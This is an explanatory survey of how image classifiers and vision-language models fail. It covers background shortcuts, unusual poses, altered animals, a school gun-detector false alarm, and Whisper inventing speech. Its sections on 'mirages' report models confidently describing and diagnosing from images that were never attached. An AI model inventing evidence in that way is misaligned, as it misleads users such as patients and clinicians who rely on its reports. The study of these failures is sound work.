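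A model that is well calibrated on photographs can still be confident about nonsense. In the comparison by Hekler and colleagues, ViT-B/16 had a fairly low calibration error on ordinary images. Yet Gupta and colleagues could get a separately trained ViT-B/16 to classify noise with 95% confidence for at least half of its labels.

Vision-language models can also state a confidence in words, which need not match any probability inside the network. In one example from *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), researchers asked a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, where a photograph of the Togetsukyo Bridge in Kyoto was taken. Claude answered Kyoto with 90% confidence. As the researchers blurred the picture, it kept giving the right city, and its confidence fell to 80%, 75% and 70%. At the next level of blur, it answered Lake Como in Italy, and its confidence rose to 75%. A user would need to worry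 about this pattern, in which stated confidence falls sensibly as the picture gets blurrier but rises when the answer becomes wrong. In another example, with noise instead of blur, GPT-4V got confused partway through but eventually declined to answer. These are single examples from older models.

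## Misleading cues and unfamiliar views of familiar things

The blurred photograph of the Togetsukyo Bridge had a right answer, which Claude was able to give. Pictures of a cow on a beach, a bus on its roof and a dog with five legs also have right answers. A model that gets one of these wrong has a suitable label available, but fails because the picture differs from what usually accompanied that label in training.

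### Cows on grass

Training rewards a model for using any feature that correlates with the right label, even an irrelevant one. Researchers call the result shortcut learning. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with cows, which tend to appear on green pasture, so a classifier may predict "cow" mainly from the grass.

Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of cows, 95 on grass and 5 on sand, and 100 photographs of camels, 95 on sand and 5 on grass. A model that classifies them by the ground alone gets 190 of the 200 right. It would also score about 95% on new photographs collected in the same way, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal that it labels a cow on a beach as a camel.

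If all 100 cows had stood on grass and all 100 camels on sand, nothing in the photographs would show whether "cow" refers to the animal or to the grass. The ten exceptions do settle this, since only the animal matches the label in all 200 pictures, but they give training little reason to look beyond the ground. The usual loss for a picture is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the right label. A model that gives each animal 50% has an average loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. One that looks only at the ground, and gives 95% to the animal that usually stands on it, has an average loss of

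$$-0.95\ln 0.95 - 0.05\ln 0.05 \approx 0.199$$

Using the ground alone removes 71% of the loss. A large network may remove most of the rest by memorising the ten unusual pictures, without learning to recognise cows in general.

A model can also get the beach cow wrong after learning a fair amount about cows. Suppose it has a shape detector that correctly identifies 90% of cows and 90% of camels, whatever the background. Of the 5 cows and 95 camels on sand in the training pictures, the detector will classify an average of 4.5 cows and 9.5 camels as cows. Only 4.5 of those 14 animals, or 32%, are cows. So even when the detector classifies the beach cow's shape correctly, a model that weighs both shape and background correctly will call it a camel with 68% confidence.

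That answer is perfectly calibrated on the training set. It is wrong for beaches where cows are as common as camels, because the ground there doesn't help tell them apart and the shape alone gives a 90% chance of a cow. The shape would outweigh the ground only if the shape detector were right more than 95% of the time. Softmax confidence depends only on the gap between logits, so a stronger background cue would make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

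Image classifiers use backgrounds to identify objects. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which classifiers could sometimes name an object after researchers had removed it and left only the background.

### Familiar objects in random poses

Unfamiliar views cause errors even without a misleading background. Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D computer models and kept the 30 best, 20 of vehicles and 10 of street objects such as traffic lights. They rendered each object against a plain background and tested Inception-v3, a Google image classifier with about 77% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy was 83% on 36 standard views of each object, so the rendering itself did not cause the errors.

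The researchers then rotated each object at random, moved it to a random place in the camera's view, and repeated this under three levels of lighting. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in only 3.09% of poses. The often-quoted figure that it misclassified familiar objects in 97% of their poses comes from this result.

That figure comes from a test that made every rotation equally likely, so upside-down buses were as common as upright ones, and it does not measure how often the classifier would fail on street scenes. The test also varied the distance, and the correct answers were concentrated among objects close to the camera, which suggests that some of the others were too small in the image to recognize. Still, Alcorn and colleagues found real photographs on the internet that the classifier also got wrong, including some of flipped-over vehicles, and reproduced their poses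 with the 3D models.

Small movements of an object could change Inception-v3's answer. The researchers started from random poses that it had classified correctly, changed one setting at a time, and recorded the smallest change that produced an error. This was typically about 8 degrees for pitch, 9 for roll and 10 for yaw. A sideways shift of two pixels or a 5.4% change in the object's size in the image could also cause an error. These figures may exaggerate the classifier's sensitivity to standard views, such as a bus seen from the front, because many of the random starting poses were probably near the limit of what it could recognise.

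Inception-v3 made most of its errors with low confidence. The median probability for its top label was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right, which fits the drift towards caution that Kang and colleagues found with other unfamiliar images. But it still gave the 30 objects 797 different wrong labels between them with at least 70% confidence, and the median object received 240 of these.

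Alcorn and colleagues also report that the poses transferred to other classifiers. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. The AlexNet result is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. The wrong labels usually differed from Inception-v3's, with AlexNet giving the same label in 10.1% of cases and ResNet-50 in 27.7%.

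One possible cause is that people usually photograph things from a few angles, so the training set lacks most other views. Adding the missing views did help, but mainly with objects the model had already seen. After AlexNet was retrained on random poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on them fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new 3D objects, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%, so the network had learned how particular buses and trucks look from every side without learning how rotation changes the appearance of buses in general.

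### Photographs that classifiers get wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues looked for failures in ordinary photographs instead of making them with software. They downloaded user-labeled pictures from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50. They discarded any picture for which either network classified even one of ten crops correctly or gave the right label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion could occur, such as Persian cat for lynx, and picked out clear, unambiguous pictures by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 categories. "Adversarial" in the paper's title refers to this selection process.

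Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after filtering with the networks and 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions. The researchers chose 80 of these. Scores on ImageNet-A therefore show how badly classifiers do on their hardest images, not how common such images are.

Ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on standard ImageNet photographs from the same 200 categories. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the ImageNet-A photographs, scored about 2% on them. The researchers estimate that their graduate students got about 90% right.

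Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described several cues that appeared to mislead image classifiers. The classifiers associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Other errors involved texture or shape, such as thin radiating lines that led to the label "harvestman", a long-legged relative of the spider. For a series of pictures of a swimming alligator, the predictions included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. The proposed cues are plausible, and heatmaps of the regions that influenced the predictions support some of them, but the researchers did not test each cue by adding or removing it.

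Standard remedies helped very little. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%. Pasting part of one training photograph into another, the best of several ways of altering the training images, raised this to 7.3%. Training on about ten times as many photographs brought the score to 11.41%. Fine-tuning on 80% of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve results on the remaining 20%, much as training AlexNet on new poses had hardly helped it with new objects. Changes to the network's design helped more. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, had the highest score in the paper, 28.2%.

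The pose experiments date from 2018, and the paper's latest ImageNet-A scores are from 2021. There seem to be no published scores on either test for the leading models of 2026. The rise in ImageNet-A scores from 2% to 28% suggests that later models would do considerably better on that test. More recent evidence comes from vision-language models, on different kinds of tests.

### Vision-language models and hard-to-spot objects

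For OODBench, their February 2026 benchmark, Lin and colleagues looked for objects that vision-language models tend to represent poorly. The training data of most of these models is secret, so the researchers used two smaller image-and-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to find the objects. They started with four public collections of everyday photographs and street scenes in which people had already labelled the objects, and used each model to score how well each label fitted its picture. They flagged an object if its label scored below 0.05 or another label scored higher, and checked a sample by hand. Objects flagged with both models make up the hard set, and those flagged with only one make up an easier set.

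The objects are common things such as people and vehicles, but they have an unusual form or appear unexpectedly in a scene that is mainly about something else. Lin and colleagues asked the models two opposite questions about each object, "Does this image contain a [class]?" and "Does this image not contain a [class]?", so a model that always answers yes gets half of them right.

All ten models in the study scored much lower on the hard objects, most by 20 to 30 percentage points. GPT-4o fell from 92% to 65%. The table gives results for the other nine, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

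| Model | Ordinary objects | Hard objects | Hard objects, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 91% | 64% | 73% |
| InternVL2-8B | 91% | 59% | 69% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 92% | 58% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90% | 69% | 69% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 91% | 67% | 65% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 85% | 63% | 64% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 93% | 66% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89% | 61% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 85% | 61% | 56% |

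Step-by-step reasoning raised three models' scores by about ten points, made little difference to three others and lowered the rest, including GPT-4o's. It also lowered some models' scores on ordinary objects, from 92% to 78% for GPT-4o and from 85% to 65% for LLaVA-NeXT.

Even the gains may have little to do with seeing better. On questions where the right answer was yes, Gemini scored 66% without the reasoning step and 65% with it. All of its improvement came from questions where the right answer was no, where its score rose from about 61% to 82% (calculated from its published accuracy and recall). Since the hard objects are in their pictures, those questions ask whether the object is absent. The extra steps probably helped Gemini handle the negative wording more than they helped it find the object.

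It is less clear how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity. An object that has little to do with the main scene is often small or partly hidden, and people also miss such objects. Lin and colleagues repeated the selection with other scoring models and got similar results, so the gap doesn't depend on quirks of CLIP or BLIP-2. But those models also score how well a text fits an image, and would presumably give low scores to small objects too. The tested models are also no longer the leading ones, so the figures may well overstate the gap for current systems.

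### Animals with an extra leg

Tests that alter a familiar object avoid part of this difficulty, because the changed feature can be large and in plain view. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to draw well-known animals from the side and then add a leg. They checked the results by hand and kept 91 animals, 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They asked five models how many legs each animal had: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

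Average accuracy was 2.12%. On unaltered pictures of the same kinds of subject, all five models had scored 100%.

The perfect score shows that the models could give the usual answers, but not that they could count. A model that answers "four" for every dog without counting legs also scores 100% on normal dogs. A model that counts poorly might also answer "four" for a five-legged dog, even if it isn't relying on a memorized answer, since four is off by only one.

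The rest of the study makes memory a more likely explanation. Vo and colleagues also altered national flags, chessboards and other game boards, and the logos of car and shoe brands. The models averaged 17.05% accuracy over the whole benchmark, and 75.7% of all answers were the familiar ones that the researchers had written down in advance, such as three stripes for an Adidas logo altered to have four. The models did no better than chance on optical illusions, half of which were in their original form and half altered to reverse the right answer. A model that always gives the textbook answer would also get half of these right.

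Most of a picture of a five-legged dog looks like a normal dog, and the dogs in training data almost always had four legs. The familiar parts therefore act as the misleading cue, as a bicycle's frame did for its missing saddle. Accuracy rose by 21 points when Vo and colleagues masked out the backgrounds, and fell by 2 to 6 points when they wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture. Higher resolution made little difference, so the altered parts were probably not too small for the models to see.

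A misleading cue can also come from the input itself rather than from training. The researchers drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models could not have memorised these grids, but they often answered as if the odd cell followed the pattern.

The questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", were worded neutrally. Earlier benchmarks often included a false statement in the question, which makes it hard to know whether the picture or the text misled the model. The same models also did poorly when asked whether the animal had four legs, so their errors are not limited to questions that ask for a count.

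On part of the benchmark, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models' reasoning got longer, then declined as it got longer still. The longer reasoning may not have caused the decline, because models may write more about the pictures they find hardest. All five models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Whether the evidence reaches the model

A model that reports four legs on a five-legged dog may have failed to detect the fifth leg, or may have detected it and still given the usual answer. More detailed image processing would help with the first problem but not necessarily the second. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two problems by asking models about the colour, material or shape of objects in ordinary photographs.

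The researchers studied LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two fairly small models that turn an image into tokens and place these before the question. At each layer, they passed the numbers for the object's tokens through the model's output head, which ranks every word in the vocabulary. For a yellow car, they checked whether "yellow" ranked above "red", "blue" and other colours. They then used a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to decide from the rankings at all layers whether the model held evidence for the right answer.

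The probe found such evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can be mistaken, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was present, and $a$ the share in which the probe found nothing. If the probe finds nothing in at least a share $b$ of the cases where evidence is truly absent, then

$$a \ge b\,(1-\mu), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{a}{b}$$

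To estimate $b$, they made the object harder to see, for example by blurring it, and measured how often the probe then found nothing. This assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is absent as when the object is merely obscured. The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

The researchers also made the models give more weight to the part of the image that contained the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not, which supports their interpretation. However, the photographs were ordinary, and a car's colour is easier to represent than an extra leg. The results make it plausible that models often encode the evidence that would contradict a misleading cue, but nobody has yet shown this for the altered animals.

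### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system mistook a packet of crisps for a firearm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside with friends after football practice and had been eating Doritos. The county's schools had installed the system, made by Omnilert, in 2023. According to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, the system searches frames from 7,000 school cameras for people and the objects around them.

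The software flagged Allen as possibly holding a gun. Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image, decided that the object closely resembled a gun, and forwarded the image to the school system with a short video. Trained staff there are supposed to decide whether the alert is valid. According to The Banner, they notify the police if they validate an alert, and nobody takes any action if they cancel it.

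They cancelled it. The timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) runs as follows:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two school safety officials and an official from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The school's principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school. He calls the local precinct, because it is after school hours.
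- 7:23 p.m.: The first police officer arrives, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the packet.

Why the principal reported an alert that her colleagues had cancelled 11 minutes earlier is in dispute. The school system's spokesperson first said that she had not known about the cancellation. Allen and three other students sued the school system, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, they allege that she overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on this. (The news coverage isn't consistent either: CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* puts the cancellation after the search, which contradicts the official timeline.)

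Omnilert at first defended the result. Its spokesperson told The Banner that the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen held it had caused the mistake, and that the image still looked like a gun to most people. The company added in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the system had "operated as designed". The county's school superintendent also said the program had worked as intended by raising an alert for people to check.

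The claim that most people would see a gun is doubtful. Omnilert's reviewers saw one, but the three officials cleared the alert within about two minutes. Allen, who said the police had shown him the image, thought it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders could not judge it.

The part of Omnilert's explanation about how Allen held the packet is plausible. Pictures of people with guns nearly always show a hand gripping something, so a similar grip could mislead the detector. Without tests on the software itself, however, this remains a guess.

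Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and concluded that the system had not discriminated by skin colour, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The school district told The Banner that the inspector general's report affirmed what it had told the school community after an internal review.

The complaint also alleges that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, as IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports. If that rating were a calibrated probability, about nine in ten alerts with the same rating would involve a real gun. But the lawsuit cites a figure from the inspector general that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives that needed no police response, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed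 police response*. The ratings of the other alerts are not public, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give good reason not to read 90% as the chance that Allen had a gun.

Such a high share of false alarms is not surprising when guns are so rare. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day, which would be about one a day for every 580 cameras. By November 2026 Omnilert had changed its tone, telling the same station that the students' ordeal "should not have happened". But it defended the low threshold for alerts, arguing that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome and that trained people review every alert. CBS News reported that the system had failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025.

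## Answers about images and sounds that are missing or contradicted

The pictures of five-legged dogs clearly showed the extra leg. In other cases, the model has no evidence at all, such as when a user asks about an X-ray that failed to upload or when a recording contains no speech to transcribe.

### Pictures that nobody attached

In *Mirage*, a March 2026 Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to vision-language models without the images. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants gave confident answers more than 60% of the time on average.

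The details could be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro counted "ninety-eight people" in a crowd and read the number on a Texas licence plate. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each citing anatomy that matched its answer.

GPT-5 also served as the judge. It checked each answer for any sign of uncertainty or any mention of a missing image, and counted answers with neither as "mirages", the researchers' term for confident descriptions of images that don't exist. It didn't check whether the answer described anything, so a vague general reply could count too. The answers in the 20 published examples clearly describe made-up images, but the researchers picked those examples, so they may not be typical.

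Adding an instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data" raised most models' rates to between 90% and 100%. The models detected the missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces than when software called them directly, but this difference disappeared if the message indicated one attachment. A failed upload is therefore probably among the worst cases, since the software may already have indicated that a file is attached.

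Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, again without attaching anything. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but together they were outnumbered by diseases, including melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis" and falsely stated that an image was attached, both of which encourage a model to name a disease. The test covered only one model, and others may not favor disease in the same way. GPT-5 called a nonexistent chest X-ray normal, which could be more dangerous for a patient whose real X-ray failed to upload.

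### High scores without the images

A model can invent a description and still choose the right answer. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six published tests of visual understanding, with and without the visual input. Without the images or video frames, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average, ranging from 60% to 99% on individual tests. Medical tests were at the upper end.

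These percentages include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random choice would score 20%, which is 33% of the score with images. Subtracting 20 points from both scores leaves 23.8 out of 41.5, so the model still kept 57% of its accuracy above chance, which is a lot for a test of what a model can see.

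The questions themselves contain many clues to the answers. The researchers trained a small language model that can't process images on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On a held-out test from the same collection, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its extensive practice with this set of questions gave it an advantage, so its score doesn't measure its ability to read an X-ray.

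To get a fairer test, Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from each of three tests. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is worse than random choice. The filter evidently also tends to keep questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, so the remaining scores probably understate the models' visual ability.

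GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three tests the researchers tried when the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level material, it fell in 23 of 30 subjects. The researchers infer that the model reasons cautiously from what the question states when told to guess, but proceeds as if it had the image when the prompt doesn't mention that it's missing. It then draws on patterns from training that link a question's wording to its answer, they infer, including patterns that people can't easily spot. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the test, which fits this explanation.

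However, the new sentence in the guessing experiment also asked for a written reason, and it conflicted with the rest of the instructions, which still told the model to use the image. Either the request or the conflict could have lowered the model's accuracy. The experiment used only GPT-5.1, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not identified the internal mechanism.

### Mirage and hallucination

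Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. They define a hallucination as a model adding unsupported details to an otherwise real situation, such as an invented citation in a requested essay. In a mirage, the model gets the situation itself wrong by proceeding as if it had received an image. They add that a mirage need not contain a false answer.

That last point applies only to the answer. If a model chooses option B because of dark granules in a micrograph but has no evidence of the granules, its description is a hallucination even if B is correct. The first distinction isn't clear-cut either. A chatbot that names a capital for the fictional country of Freedonia has also misunderstood its situation, and most people would call that a hallucination.

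A mirage is best treated as one kind of hallucination, but the separate name is useful because the usual checks miss this failure. An answer key won't catch it when the answer is right, and the written reasoning looks the same as reasoning about a real image. Asking the question again without the image can reveal it.

### Why training permits it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, published that October, trace mirages to the way models learn. Their explanation starts with the value of an image during training. Conditional mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the answer, for someone who already has the question. With $A$ for the answer, $V$ for the image and $Q$ for the question, it is

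$$I(A;V\mid Q) = H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,V)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(A\mid Q)$ is the lowest average loss that a model can reach from the question alone, and $H(A\mid Q,V)$ is the lowest it can reach with the image as well. The difference is how much the best possible model's average loss would rise if it ignored images.

Suppose the answer to "Is there a fracture in this X-ray?" is "yes" in 95% of training examples, and the X-ray always shows the correct answer. A model that reads every X-ray perfectly has a loss of zero. A model that ignores the X-rays and always gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.199, the same as the model that told cows from camels by the ground. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, a model that ignored the X-rays would have an average loss of at least 0.693.

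When the question nearly determines the answer, training does little to make a model use the image. The language part of a vision-language model has also already been trained extensively on text. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this part can guess well from the start, which leaves the visual part with little error to learn from.

Using the image is still a better strategy than ignoring it if the image adds any information, and the argument is strong only where the image adds little. In the researchers' collection, which covers ten domains from chest X-rays to documents, images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. Where images helped most, a model that ignored them would do very badly in training.

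The second part of the explanation applies even to a model that reads images well. If every training question comes with its own image, the loss never depends on what the model does when the image is missing. Training leaves that response open. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that would be likely to accompany the question:

$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing) = \int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)\,dv \approx p(a\mid q,v^\star)$$

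Here $\varnothing$ stands for the missing image, $\hat p(v\mid q)$ is how likely image $v$ is to accompany question $q$, and $v^\star$ is the most likely image. The approximation works if one kind of image dominates. People tend to photograph moles that worry them, so a model asked about a missing picture of a mole may answer as if the picture showed a suspicious one. That would explain why Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses tended towards disease.

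### Training with blank and wrong images

The researchers' remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the projector, which converts image features into a form the language model can use. The projector learns to match each question with its own image rather than with four others. The second stage presents each of 3,000 training questions four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. The model learns to answer when the image is right and decline in the other three cases.

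Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten models in 15 training runs and tested them on 1,000 new questions, again in four versions each. Before training, the models answered as if a blank or wrong image supported the question in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases. After training, they did so in 2.9% to 18.1%. Both ranges are probably too high, because the automated judge flagged more such answers than human reviewers did.

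Training also led to false abstention, in which a model fails to answer questions about valid images. Across four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different random seeds, the false abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. The lowest mirage rate among the 15 trained runs was 2.9%, from a run of InternVL3-8B that had a false abstention rate of 44.3%. That run's accuracy on valid images was 35.9%, down from 52.9% before training.

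Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same domain, such as another patient's chest X-ray. A doctor would find this second kind of error especially hard to notice, because the description might fit the other patient perfectly.

The researchers also retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples, using the second stage alone:

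| Training examples | Mirages, blank image | Mirages, wrong image, same domain | Mirages, wrong image, other domain | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Right and wrong images | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four versions | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
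| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

More training on ordinary examples made mirages much more common, which supports the claim that ordinary training doesn't discourage them. Teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about valid images didn't help it decline questions about invalid ones, which required training on invalid images.

The benefit of practice carried over to MMStar, a separate test, where the full method cut the mirage rate from 38.0% to 5.2% without reducing accuracy. Increasing model size also helps, but does not eliminate the problem. The original Qwen2.5-VL models had mirage rates of 45.0% at 7 billion parameters, 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion.

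These experiments support the remedy more strongly than they support the theory. Ahmed and colleagues proved that a model that ignores images cannot be optimal under one particular way of contrasting right and wrong images, but their first stage used a different contrast, which the proof doesn't cover. When they tried the contrast from the proof in a side experiment, mirages stayed near their original level. They also did not estimate the conditional mutual information in their data or test their assumption that models fill in a likely image.

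The first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In one comparison, the rate was 6.1% with the second stage alone and 6.0% with both stages. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from training the model on blank and wrong images.

### Signs inside the model

A model that can answer without an image might also ignore one it is given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing.

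They then trained probes to predict the label from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute. To keep the probes from relying on the topic, they paired different wordings of the same question about the same image, one with each label. Linear probes on the main stream of activations were right 57–75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the words of the replies was right 45–67% of the time. The probes were more accurate in every comparison, but in one case by only 1.3 points (68.0% to 66.7%).

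Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% in one case. However, the labels also come from comparing replies with and without the image, so these probes may have partly learned the labelling rule.

Ben-Levi and colleagues found no signal in the vision encoder, which processes the image before the language model receives it. This was inevitable for the paired questions, because both questions in a pair have the same image and the encoder never receives the question.

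The researchers propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the wording without using visual information. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that. The probes worked best on a set of short radiology questions. GPT-5-mini rated 98% of the mirage-like cases in that set as impossible to answer without the image, compared with 58% and 50% in the other two sets. The researchers think this suggests that the radiology mirages are mostly of the second kind, but they call it a hypothesis because they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

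### When the prompt contradicts the picture

Models can also give wrong answers when the image is present but the prompt misdescribes it. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this with counting. The researchers showed photographs to three models of about seven billion parameters each. For each model, they kept only the photographs in which it had counted the objects correctly, then asked it to describe too many objects, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three.

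When the picture contained two to four objects, the models accepted the false number in about 20–40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. Above four objects, they accepted it in close to 80–90% of cases, regardless of how far off it was. In one example, a model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

The models were also less confident in their own counts when there were more objects. If a model is unsure whether it sees seven birds or eight, it is fairly reasonable to accept "eight" from a user who can presumably see the picture, but this kind of uncertainty can't explain accepting fifty extra cats. The correlation between confidence and giving in to the prompt was moderate in two models (0.37 and 0.46) and weak in the third (0.10).

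To find the mechanism, the researchers studied attention heads, small units in each layer that move information between positions in the input. They disabled each head in turn by replacing its output with its average output, and ranked the heads by how often this restored the true count. Then they disabled the top three in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other models.

| Model | False number, before | False number, after | True number, before | True number, after |
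|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43% | 1% | 46% | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL | 57% | 3% | 38% | 71% |
| Janus-Pro | 64% | 10% | 31% | 71% |

Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect, and the models could still count about as well as before when the prompt contained no false number. Many of the important heads were in the first layer. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same language model with different vision components, and five of their ten most influential heads were the same. The researchers conclude that these heads copy the number from the prompt before the model has combined much of the text with the image.

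The same heads also affected answers about colour. When a prompt described a yellow banana as purple, for example, the models usually called it purple too. Disabling the heads reduced such errors from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Some of the improvement came from answers that left out the colour, which made up 10–16% of answers afterwards. Larger models may work differently.

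A prompt about an image can also have a false premise, as a text-only question can, if it refers to an object that isn't there. In *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues asked five models about everyday photographs. For a baseball scene, they asked whether the image contained a bat (present), a statue (absent) and a baseball cap (plausible but absent). They then asked what logo was on the batter's cap.

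On the 3,000 photographs with human-labelled objects, the models recognised at least 92% of the objects that were present and correctly ruled out at least 85% of the unrelated ones. They ruled out 55–87% of the plausible but absent objects. When a question assumed that such an object was present, they corrected the assumption only 6–65% of the time. Khayatan and colleagues attribute this last drop mainly to the influence of the text. The format may also have contributed, because the first three types of question asked for a yes or no, while the last required the model to correct the assumption unprompted.

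The researchers trained two of the models to prefer replies that matched the image. The share of false assumptions that LLaVA-1.5-7B corrected rose from 6% to 85%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 58% to 83%. But on another test, accuracy on questions about objects that were in the image fell from 100% to 72% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 88% to 70% for Qwen2-VL-7B. As with TIDE, the training also made the models reject some valid questions.

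### Speech that nobody spoke

Speech recognition systems have a similar problem with silence and noise. Whisper, a widely used system that OpenAI released in 2022, has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes the transcript token by token, like a language model.

The best-known study, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), tested Whisper on recordings from AphasiaBank, a collection used to study the language disorder aphasia. Whisper added invented text to 187 of 13,140 segments, or 1.4%, according to Healthcare Brew (2024). In one example from the paper, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added sentences about a "terror knife" and a man who killed a number of people. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

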